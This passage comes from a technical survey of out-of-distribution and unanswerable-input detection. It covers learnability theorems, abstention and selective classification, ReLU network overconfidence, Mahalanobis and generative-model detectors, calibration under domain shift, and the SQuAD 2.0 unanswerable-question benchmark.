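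It fails when the two distributions overlap. Suppose a system must judge from a question's wording alone whether a privacy policy answers it. "Do you sell my data?" always has an answer, but "How long do you keep my data?" has one in some policies and not in others. Let the second question make up 20 percent of the answerable questions and all of the unanswerable ones. Accepting every question gives no errors on the answerable ones, and rejecting every question gives none on the unanswerable ones, so the right-hand side is zero. But a single classifier must either accept or reject the second question. Accepting it gives an error rate of α, the share of questions that are unanswerable, and rejecting it gives 0.2 · (1 − α). Accepting is better if a tenth of the questions are unanswerable (10 percent errors against 18), but rejecting is better if half are (10 percent against 50). Training examples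 that are all answerable give no information about α, so the system can't learn from them which choice is better.

Fang and colleagues derive two main impossibility theorems from the condition. One is that, if the pair of distributions is unrestricted, the task is unlearnable for any class of classifiers whose members differ in which inputs they accept.

The other theorem covers distributions that never overlap. It uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line the VC dimension is 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two points but can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that enough examples will produce a classifier close to the best in the class. But here the task is unlearnable if the class has a finite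 VC dimension, can reject any chosen input, and can accept infinitely many inputs.

The necessary condition fails for intervals when the answerable inputs are at 0.1 and 0.9 and the unanswerable ones are at 0.5. One interval accepts both answerable inputs, and another rejects 0.5, but no interval does both.

The paper also proves similar impossibility results for the weaker goal of ranking inputs so that in-distribution ones tend to come above the rest. The difficulty therefore does not come only from choosing a good cut-off.

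A richer class of classifiers can help when the number of possible inputs is finite. For one-class learning without overlap, Fang and colleagues show that the task is then learnable if and only if the class contains every possible classifier, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. This result assumes that the class can accept everything and can reject any given input. They also show that a large enough ordinary neural network can learn the task without overlap if the inputs are finite in number, but no network of fixed size can if they are infinite.

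Digital inputs are always finite in number, but this helps little in practice because the unanswerable inputs might all be copies of any single input the system hasn't seen. A learner guaranteed to handle every such possibility must reject nearly everything outside its training set. If N inputs are equally likely and all answerable, N random examples leave about 37 percent of them unseen. For chess positions, N is far too large to collect that many examples.

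Several positive results assume more about the distributions:

- The in-distribution is one of a finite number of possibilities. The task is then learnable exactly when, for each possibility, a single classifier comes close to the best result both on the in-distribution and on every out-distribution that could accompany it. This also requires the inputs to lie in a bounded region.
- An equal mixture of in- and out-distribution inputs covers a known region fairly evenly, with no very dense or very thin places. If the class also has a limited capacity and contains a perfect classifier for every pair of distributions, the task is learnable. A learner can look for a classifier that accepts the training examples and as little else of the region as possible.
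- The two kinds of input are at least some distance apart. With suitable classifiers and a bounded input space, the task is learnable, and comparing each input with its nearest training examples is enough.

Fang and colleagues argue that the first of these fits practice because researchers have only finitely many datasets. That doesn't follow, because the people who later use the system could give it inputs from any of infinitely many distributions.

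The assumption of even coverage is a poor fit for a corpus with gaps, because it implies that any part of the region without in-distribution inputs is full of out-distribution ones. The learner will treat any answerable inputs that the corpus omits as unanswerable. None of these theorems distinguishes an input without an answer from an answerable input of a kind that the corpus lacks. A system with such a guarantee could truthfully respond "I don't know" to the inputs it flags, but not "it's impossible to tell".

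### What more examples can achieve

Some of these negative results depend on requiring the same number of examples to be enough for every pair of distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learnability and compare it with a weaker, non-uniform kind. A non-uniform learner draws examples until it has enough. It always stops, and its result meets the accuracy target with high probability, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need.

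The weaker goal doesn't help if the only assumption is that answerable and unanswerable inputs never overlap. Suppose answerable inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for a minuscule gap around some point x, and the unanswerable inputs are all at x. If the gap is small enough, no realistic sample will reveal it. A system that accepts a share a of the line will make errors at the rate

(1 − α) · (1 − a) + α · a

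on average over the possible positions of x. When half the inputs are unanswerable, this equals 50 percent for every a, which is no better than tossing a coin. Yet a perfect classifier exists, namely the one that accepts everything except x, and it comes from a class with VC dimension 1. Garov and Chaudhuri use that class to disprove an earlier conjecture by Fang's group that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever a perfect classifier exists.

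Further assumptions make a difference:

| Assumption about answerable and unanswerable inputs | Is non-uniform learning always possible? | Is uniform learning always possible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They never overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only if the answerable inputs also fit within a known diameter |
| They never overlap, and the density of one kind changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Only if the answerable inputs also fit within a known diameter |
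| They never overlap, and the answerable inputs form a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As in the previous row, with the answerable inputs spread continuously, without concentrating on curves or points | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

Most of the positive results come from one cautious procedure. The learner considers every pair of distributions that could have produced its training examples, and accepts an input only if none of these pairs would make it an out-distribution input, so it never accepts an unanswerable input. Whether it eventually accepts nearly all answerable inputs must be determined in each case.

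If answerable and unanswerable inputs are more than τ apart, the learner can safely accept everything within τ of a training example. As examples accumulate, these neighbourhoods cover more of the answerable inputs. If the answerable inputs form a million equally common clusters, far from one another, the learner needs an example from nearly every cluster to cover nearly all of them. Since there could be any number of clusters, no fixed number of examples is always enough. Limiting how far apart inputs can be limits the number of clusters, but that limit can be enormous. In 100 dimensions, a cube with sides of 10τ contains 10^100 cubes with sides of τ.

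A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the answerable region is convex, the learner can accept everything between its examples. This works well on a line but can fail in a disc, because if nearly all the answerable inputs lie on the rim, a polygon through any number of examples misses the rest of the rim. The last row of the table rules out such cases.

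### Which assumptions real tasks satisfy

The assumption that the two kinds of input lie far apart is plausible for some comparisons, such as photographs against images of handwritten digits. It is much less plausible for unanswerable inputs, because examples like exp(x²) and the board with two black kings can lie very close to answerable ones unless the measure of similarity already reflects what makes an input answerable.

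Gradual changes in density have a similar problem. If the density of answerable inputs falls smoothly to zero at the boundary, few answerable inputs can lie close to it. But people do pose answerable problems there. The integral of 2x · exp(x²) is a standard exercise, although it differs only by the factor 2x from the integral of exp(x²), which has no elementary form.

Clear photographs don't form a convex set, since the average of two is a double exposure. Functions with elementary integrals do, because any weighted average of them also has an elementary integral. A learner that accepts only weighted averages of its training functions will therefore never accept a function without an elementary integral, but it will also decline almost every function that has one. The theorem that such a learner eventually accepts nearly every answerable input doesn't apply here, because it requires a finite-dimensional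 space and the elementary functions span an infinite-dimensional one.

All the theorems by Fang's group and by Garov and Chaudhuri also assume that training examples and answerable test inputs come from the same distribution. A corpus that omits a region breaks this assumption. The cautious procedure can still avoid accepting unanswerable inputs if its other assumptions hold, but the guarantee that it accepts most answerable inputs covers only the kinds in the corpus.

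Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because benchmark data has properties that make detection easier, or because the detectors face typical cases rather than the worst ones. Both explanations are reasonable, and either would make success on a benchmark weak evidence that a detector can recognise unanswerable inputs that lie close to answerable ones.

### Answering only where every consistent rule agrees

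A system can also guarantee that its answers are correct by abstaining on some inputs. In 1988 Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan proposed that a learner should keep every rule in a given class that fits its training examples and answer only where all of these rules agree. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed the same strategy in 2010. If the class contains the correct rule and the training labels are right, the correct rule is always among those kept, so any unanimous answer is correct.

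Suppose a system must judge whether a photograph is sharp enough for someone to read a label in it. Sharpness runs from 0 to 1, and a photograph is readable if its sharpness is at or above an unknown threshold. The training set has an unreadable photograph at 0.2 and a readable one at 0.7, so the threshold is above 0.2 and at most 0.7. Every threshold in that range makes photographs at 0.2 or below unreadable and those at 0.7 or above readable, so the system answers in those cases and abstains in between. Adding a readable photograph at 0.5 to the training set would narrow the range where it abstains to between 0.2 and 0.5.

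With enough training photographs, the system rarely abstains on new ones from the same source. When n training photographs and a new one are all drawn at random from that source, the system abstains only if the new one is either the sharpest unreadable photograph or the least sharp readable one among all n + 1. Each of the n + 1 photographs is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of abstaining is at most 2/(n + 1), or 2 percent with 99 training photographs.

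The protection against errors holds wherever the photographs come from, but a change in their source can make the system useless. If the system has only the two original examples and its users send only photographs between 0.3 and 0.6, it will abstain on all of them and make no mistakes.

If both training photographs are readable, the threshold is at most 0.2. The system then accepts anything at 0.2 or above and abstains below that. It never declares a photograph unreadable, and no number of readable examples will let it do so without the information that some photographs are too blurred to read. Garov and Chaudhuri's cautious procedure is closely related to this one-sided case.

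All this depends on the correct rule being a threshold. If heavy sharpening makes photographs above 0.9 unreadable, the correct rule is not in the class, and the system will confidently accept a photograph at 0.95, with no sign of the mistake in the two training examples.

The obvious protection is a larger class of rules, but this makes the system abstain more often. If the class contains every possible rule, then for any unseen photograph, one rule that fits all the examples classifies it as readable and another classifies it as unreadable, so the system abstains on everything it hasn't seen. This is the two-worlds argument again, except that the system abstains instead of making an error.

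Even with a small class, the system may have to abstain constantly. Suppose the readable photographs now form an interval, because too little and too much sharpening both ruin them, and all nine training photographs, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, are unreadable. The readable interval could still be a tiny one around 0.425 or any other unseen value. The system must therefore abstain on every photograph that falls between its examples, and it would still have to do so after a thousand more unreadable examples.

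### Using unlabelled inputs from users

In the interval example, the strict rule abstains because the readable interval could be so small that few photographs would fall into it. In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Tauman Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Omar Montasser showed how to avoid most of these abstentions by allowing a few errors and using users' unlabelled inputs.

The algorithm begins with a classifier h that fits the training examples. It then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the users' inputs. If it finds one, it abstains on the inputs where the two disagree and searches again. It stops when no classifier in the class disagrees with h on more than a small share of the remaining inputs.

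In the interval example, h can be the rule that every photograph is unreadable. If the users' photographs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an interval that avoids all the training examples can contain at most about a tenth of the users' photographs. With 999 evenly spaced unreadable examples, it can contain at most about a thousandth, so the algorithm should rarely abstain. But if 30 percent of the users' photographs fall in a gap between two examples, an interval covering them disagrees with h on all of them, and the algorithm abstains on that 30 percent.

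A short calculation gives the approximate guarantee when there are n training examples and n unlabelled inputs, the class has VC dimension d, and the search stops once no disagreement exceeds a fraction ε.

- The correct classifier belongs to the class and fits the training examples, so by the end it disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the inputs that remain. The errors are therefore at most ε.
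- Each round marks more than a share ε of the users' inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. In each round, the two classifiers agree on all n training examples, so they disagree on only about d/n of the distribution that produced those examples. Over all rounds, the algorithm abstains on at most about d/(nε) of that distribution.

Setting ε to √(d/n) makes both quantities about √(d/n), apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 1 percent. The bound on errors holds for any user inputs, including ones picked by an adversary. Like the strict rule, it requires the correct classifier to be in the class.

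The bound on abstentions applies only to inputs like those in the corpus. On users' inputs, the abstention rate can exceed the bound by up to the total variation distance between the corpus and user distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. If the corpus covers 60 percent of users' inputs in the right proportions and omits the rest, that distance is 40 percentage points. The system might then decline every input from the omitted region, whether or not it has an answer. The system can learn from the unlabelled inputs that the corpus omits a region its users' inputs come from, but not which inputs in that region are answerable.

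The search for a disagreeing classifier can also take too long to be practical, even for fairly simple classes. In 2023 Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan introduced testable learning with distribution shift, which judges the users' inputs as a batch. The learner first runs a test on the training examples and the users' unlabelled inputs. It returns a classifier only if the inputs pass, and that classifier is guaranteed to have a low error rate on the users' distribution. The test must pass inputs that come from the training distribution, so the learner can't meet the guarantee by rejecting everything.

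They found efficient algorithms for several classes, including halfspaces, which divide the inputs by a flat boundary, when the training inputs follow a standard bell-shaped distribution. In 2024 Surbhi Goel, Abhishek Shetty, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan developed versions that also accept inputs whose distribution has shifted slightly. These guarantees depend on assumptions about the class and the training distribution that would be hard to verify for a corpus of photographs or text. If a user's inputs include an omitted region, a failed test would be a useful warning, but the user still wouldn't know which answers to distrust.

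### The price of a guarantee

The two-worlds argument also sets a limit on how little a system can abstain. If the system always answers, its error rates in the omitted region add up to at least 100 percent across the two worlds. If it abstains on a share a of the inputs there, the total is still at least 1 − a, so in at least one world

error rate in the omitted region ≥ (1 − a) / 2

To guarantee an error rate of at most 5 percent in both worlds, the system must abstain on at least 90 percent of the omitted inputs.

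The system can answer more often with the same guarantee only if its builders rule out one of the worlds. Labelled examples from the omitted region can do this, because each one eliminates every world that is inconsistent with it. The builders can also rule out a world by making an assumption about the task, such as the assumption in the algebra problems that variable names don't matter.

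## Whether confidence or distance from the training data gives a warning

*Unanswerable Questions About Images and Texts* gives two grounds for a system to reply "I don't know". The first is that every output fits badly, so Φ_T(x, y) is small for all y in O, perhaps because the right answer isn't in O. The second is that the input is too unlike the training examples for even high scores to be trusted.

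The system already computes its scores, so it can easily check whether they are all low. If inputs far from the training set always got low scores, this check would catch them too. Davis allows that this could happen but warns against assuming it, and in experiments unfamiliar inputs often get high scores.

### How scores become confidence

A classifier usually computes a score f_k for each class k, then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

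p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + … + exp(f_K))

The largest of these probabilities is the system's confidence. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using it to detect unfamiliar inputs, and many later detectors build on the idea.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.73, and so do scores of −99 and −100. The confidence therefore doesn't show whether all the scores are low, which is the information Davis's first ground relies on.

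Suppose a vet's clinic trains a classifier to tell dogs from cats by weight, using only animals between 1 and 9 kilograms. Let x be the number of kilograms above 5, and suppose the score for "dog" exceeds the score for "cat" by 0.5x. The probability of "dog" is then

1 / (1 + exp(−0.5x))

For a 7-kilogram animal, x is 2 and the probability is 0.73. For a 25-kilogram animal, x is 20 and the probability is 0.99995. The training data included no animal that heavy, yet the classifier's confidence is much higher because it extends a straight line fitted to small animals. Its confidence is the same whether the animal is a Labrador, for which the answer is right, or a young pig, for which neither possible answer is right.

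### A theorem about distant inputs

Many neural networks behave like the clinic's classifier. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

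As a number α grows, the inputs αx move outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to a region it has left, and it must eventually stay in one region. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The score with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by an ever-larger margin, so the confidence approaches 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have the same linear part in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It allows for rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest rate. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit, which images can't do because pixels have a maximum brightness.

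Hein and colleagues therefore tested image networks by multiplying random noise by increasing factors until the networks reached 99.9 percent confidence. The median factor ranged from 1.5 to 28, depending on the training data. Most of the results were no longer valid images, but when the researchers moved the pixel values back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95 percent confident on at least 98.7 percent of them.

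A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. The classifier will still be overconfident on inputs farther from the training data. With a temperature of 10, the clinic's classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.73 for the 25-kilogram animal, but 0.99995 for a 205-kilogram animal.

Radial basis function networks avoid the problem because their scores are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training examples. Hein and colleagues showed that the confidence of these networks falls to its minimum far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that ReLU networks can also avoid the problem, with a suitable extra class whose score exceeds the others far from the data.

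The clinic could add a class "neither" with the score 0.01x² − 5, taking the score for "cat" as zero. "Neither" would have the highest score for every animal above about 64 kilograms. The classifier would correctly reject a horse, but it would also reject an 80-kilogram St Bernard and still label the young pig a dog.

As a different remedy, Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and on the variations of those images that most raised confidence. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10 percent.

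| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs of other kinds of objects | 76.4% | 76.4% |

The training worked well on noise and house numbers, which look nothing like the CIFAR-10 training images, but it made no difference on photographs of other objects, which look much more like CIFAR-10.

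### Measuring distance and density

Instead of hoping that distance will show up in the confidence, a detector can measure it. Distances between raw pixels say little about what a picture shows, so most detectors use features, the numbers a network computes just before its class scores. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed a method based on the Mahalanobis distance. Write e(x) for the features of an input, μ_c for the average features of class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within classes. The detector computes

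d(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

and declines the input if d(x) is above a cut-off. The matrix Σ⁻¹ adjusts for the usual spread, so that a difference of 6 in a feature with a standard deviation of 3 counts the same as a difference of 2 in one with a standard deviation of 1.

Another approach is to train a generative model, which learns how likely different inputs are, and to decline inputs with a low probability density. Christopher Bishop suggested this in 1994, and by 2017 researchers widely expected it to work for images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that it could fail completely in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood it assigned to new images in bits per pixel value, where fewer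 bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits, and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which corresponds to a density about 2^3300 times as high for the house numbers.

A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, and one trained on celebrities' faces assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to faces. Two other types of generative model gave similar results. The effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

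The most likely input can be one that never occurs. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, but no one will ever see it, because nearly all the probability belongs to the vast number of sequences with about 600 heads. A detector that rejects only improbable sequences would accept 1,000 heads. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the higher likelihood of house-number images to simple statistics of the datasets, including how much their pixels vary.

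Later density methods test whether an input is typical, or compare its likelihood under two models. But an input can be typical by one measure and untypical by another. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, for example, 600 heads followed by 400 tails has a typical number of heads but a very untypical order. Distance methods have improved more steadily. A 2021 version of the Mahalanobis method tries to discount features that vary for irrelevant reasons, and a 2025 version, Mahalanobis++, first scales every feature vector to the same length. Broader pre-training also gives these methods better features.

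### What detectors measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such improvements can't fix the underlying problem. A confidence score measures how unsure a classifier is about which of its labels to give, and a distance score measures how unusual an input's features are. Neither measures the probability that the input comes from a different distribution.

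In their simplest experiment, they trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95 percent accuracy, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the network's features for the two animals almost entirely overlapped. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the Mahalanobis distance gave 0.537. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks.

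Classifiers can also have low confidence on familiar kinds of input when more than one label is right. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and classifiers were much less confident on these, although they come from the same source as the training images. The AUROC for distinguishing them from photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes was only about 0.6. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs also accepted 66.5 percent of unfamiliar images, on average across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images.

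To test whether the features contained the information needed to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples of both. It did much better than the ordinary detectors, so the features contained much of that information. When the researchers restricted the Mahalanobis method to the most helpful feature directions, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so someone who has only the training data can't know which to choose.

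Detection improved slowly as networks got larger. Even with the largest network tested, trained on images from across the internet, a classifier trained on both kinds of image fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest set. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but it is an estimate from a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might separate the features better.

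Generative models don't escape the criticism. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is unfamiliar rises with the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of the familiar inputs supplies only the denominator. Suppose the familiar inputs form a bell curve around 0 and the unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2. The best rule is to treat larger numbers as more suspicious. A perfect model of the familiar inputs treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, and if the unfamiliar inputs had centred on −2, the best rule would be the reverse.

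Li and colleagues also reject detecting unfamiliar inputs by measuring disagreement among many networks that fit the same data. They argue that with unlimited training data the networks would all become the same, so they would agree even on unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment, which varied only the last layer of a network, detection got worse as the training set grew.

This argument is weaker than the others because it assumes that enough data determines every parameter. Unlimited data about European mushrooms would still not determine how a network should label mushrooms from elsewhere. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) describes a method that uses this freedom. It randomly changes a network's parameters in directions that barely affect the outputs on the training data, then measures how much the network's answer to a new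 input varies. This is a practical approximation of answering only where every consistent rule agrees. Miani reports better detection than several established methods that use a similar amount of memory. The method still can't flag the dog if all the varied networks label it a cat.

### Detectors that have seen unfamiliar examples

Li and colleagues tried giving the detector some unfamiliar examples. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice. They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images. This improved detection on most of their benchmarks but cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered versions of familiar objects, which the network should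 still have recognised.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of the benefit of fitting a detector to unfamiliar examples carries over to new kinds of unfamiliar input. They fitted detectors to examples from one or more unfamiliar datasets. The usual test uses other images from those same datasets, while their stricter test uses a dataset left out of the fitting. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for a score that needs no unfamiliar examples and for a linear detector fitted to the network's features.

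| Familiar images | No fitting | Fitted, usual test | Fitted, new dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 89.1 | 98.9 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, about three-quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the one built without any unfamiliar images. The detectors had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets, which a random split can't reveal. The common practice of choosing a single number on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the gain in this way.

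Some reported failures are also artefacts of the test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a document detector with an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, which had been in the training set, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training set and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. But the corrected tests support Li and colleagues' main point. In 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

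*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that more accurate classifiers don't reliably make better detectors, so measuring accuracy on the original task can't replace testing the detector. It also reports that the particular pairing of network and detection method accounts for more than 20 percent of the variation in performance.

### Calibration and a change of source

A confidence score can be useful without detecting unfamiliar inputs, provided that it predicts how often the system is right. A system is calibrated if

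P(the answer is right | the confidence is c) = c

for every c. Among answers with a confidence of 0.6, for example, 60 percent should be right. The probability on the left depends on where the inputs come from, so a system can be calibrated on its corpus and badly miscalibrated elsewhere.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a language model, BERT, on the original SQuAD, in which the answer to every question is a phrase from the accompanying Wikipedia paragraph. They tested it on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, which used material such as news articles and web snippets. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80 percent of the time on SQuAD questions and 45 percent on the others. If equal numbers of both had that confidence, 62.5 percent of the answers would be right, so the model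 would look well calibrated on the mixture even though it was underconfident on SQuAD questions and overconfident on the others.

With a simple confidence cut-off, the system could answer at most 48.2 percent of the questions while getting 80 percent of its answers right. The team then trained a second program, a calibrator, to predict whether each answer was right. It used the system's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer, and its training data were 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from another dataset that was not used in the test. With the calibrator, the system could answer 56.1 percent of the questions at the same accuracy. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD questions allowed 53.7 percent, and perfect knowledge of which answers were right would have allowed 74.9 percent.

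The calibrator helped for every pair of datasets, but it helped most when the two were similar, such as two that both used web snippets. Nothing helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Passage length was one of the more useful clues, probably in part because it differs much between datasets. Length would mislead a calibrator if a new source had short passages and hard questions.

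### Answerable but unfamiliar, unanswerable but familiar

None of these signals was designed to measure whether an input has an answer. The hard cases are in the two mixed cells of the earlier table, which contain familiar inputs that are unanswerable and unfamiliar inputs that are answerable.

A distance test wrongly rejects answerable inputs that are merely unfamiliar. In Kamath and colleagues' experiment, every question from the other datasets was supposed to have an answer, and the system answered 18 to 48 percent of them correctly, depending on the dataset. A perfect detector of unfamiliar questions would have rejected them all, leaving the system to answer only the SQuAD half, with 81 percent accuracy. This is slightly better than the confidence cut-off but worse than the calibrator, which let through some of the unfamiliar questions.

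Whether a high acceptance rate is a failure therefore depends on what the detection is for. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a cut-off that accepted 95 percent of its usual inputs, it also accepted at least 95 percent of pairs from a dataset based on image captions. They count this as a detection failure. But the caption pairs pose the same kind of task, so accepting them is right if the model can judge them correctly. Li and colleagues themselves note that a medical system should usually handle images from a new hospital rather than merely flag them.

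Confidence does little better with unanswerable inputs that look familiar. Kamath and colleagues applied their signals to SQuAD 2.0, in which about half the test questions have no answer in the paragraph. They treated a question as unanswerable if the system's confidence was below a cut-off, which they chose to give the best score. The system got 53.1 percent of the questions right with the simple confidence score and 54.0 percent with the calibrator. It would have got 48.9 percent by declining every question. The task is hard because a paragraph can contain a plausible wrong answer. The one about *Y. pestis* names a scientist, Schuenemann, so a system that must pick a phrase has an obvious candidate for the bacterium's discoverer. Training on the unanswerable questions hardly improved the system's ability to judge which of its answers to answerable questions were right.

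For images, the best test of this case comes from ImageNet. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for photographs in ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. They found 655 that they could identify with confidence, including one of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. The correct answers are outside the output space, but the photographs came through the same collection process as the rest, and people had accepted them as examples of an ImageNet class.

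The team paired eight image classifiers with 21 detectors and set each cut-off to accept 95 percent of the correctly included photographs. The best pair, which used a version of Mahalanobis++, accepted 64.4 percent of the 655 photographs. Systems that compare images with text accepted at least 51 percent, even when they could also match an image to names outside ImageNet. These photographs are unusually hard because more than half show a close relative of the class on their label, such as a different breed of dog. On an earlier benchmark of unfamiliar photographs, the lowest error rate was less than a third as high.

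Even a rejection would not reliably show that a photograph lacks a suitable class. A cut-off that accepts 95 percent of the 48,365 validation photographs with a suitable class rejects about 2,400 of them. At that cut-off, the best of the 168 pairs would also reject about 230 of the 655 photographs without one. About 91 percent of the photographs it rejected would therefore have had a correct label available.

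## Training on unanswerable examples

If a training corpus has no examples of when to decline to answer, the obvious remedy is to add inputs labeled as unanswerable. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) did this for reading comprehension in *Know What You Don't Know*. Their dataset, SQuAD 2.0, combines SQuAD's answerable questions with 53,775 unanswerable ones about the same Wikipedia paragraphs.

### Building and scoring SQuAD 2.0

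Researchers could already make unanswerable questions automatically, either by pairing a question with another paragraph from the same article or by using rules to swap a name, number or adjective in an answerable question. Rajpurkar and colleagues instead paid people to write up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph couldn't answer. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. The writers also saw the existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write in the same style.

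One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A writer asked for the treaty's name, which the paragraph doesn't give. A system that only looks for the name of a law will answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

The usual score is F1. For an answerable question, let P be the share of words in the system's answer that belong to the correct answer, and R the share of words in the correct answer that the system gave. Then

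F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Battle of Olustee" and the system replies "Olustee", precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. On an unanswerable question, the system scores 1 for declining to answer and 0 for anything else. The overall score is the average across all questions, expressed as a percentage.

The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD, but 66.3 when trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0. People scored 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0, and a system that declined every question would have scored 48.9. About half of the systems' wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers that the question writers had in mind.

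The same system did far better when the unanswerable questions were generated automatically. On the held-out development set, it scored 67.6 with human-written questions, 83.0 with questions paired with mismatched paragraphs, and 89.6 with questions made by rule-based swaps. In each case it had trained on unanswerable questions of the same kind, so the score depends heavily on how those questions are made.

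Later systems improved quickly. *Unanswerable Questions About Images and Texts* lists scores from 74 to 83 for systems published in 2018 and 2019. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2021) reports that several systems had passed the human score by January 2021. One leading system correctly judged whether a question had an answer 94.1 percent of the time. A classifier given only the question was correct 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so most of the success came from comparing the question with the paragraph.

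A leading system that had nearly mastered SQuAD 2.0 did worse on real Google queries paired with Wikipedia pages, judging answerability correctly 82.5 percent of the time. Using the question alone gave 72.7 percent accuracy, and always choosing the more common label gave 58.9 percent. The gap with SQuAD 2.0 has several causes, since the Wikipedia pages are much longer than SQuAD's paragraphs and individual annotators agreed with the majority label only 85.6 percent of the time.

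### Taking a trained system to new material

In *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) trained a large version of the language model BERT on SQuAD 2.0, where it scored 81.0 on the development set. They then gave it single sentences with very simple questions about where or when an event happened. They made these questions from texts in which annotators had marked events, times and places.

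The test had 238 answerable questions and 496 unanswerable ones. In 250 of the unanswerable questions, called "competitive", the sentence contained a time or place that might look like the answer. For example, "John was born in New York" names a place but doesn't answer "Where did John marry?" In the other 246, the sentence contained nothing of the right type. The same sentence can't answer "When was John born?", for example, because it contains no date.

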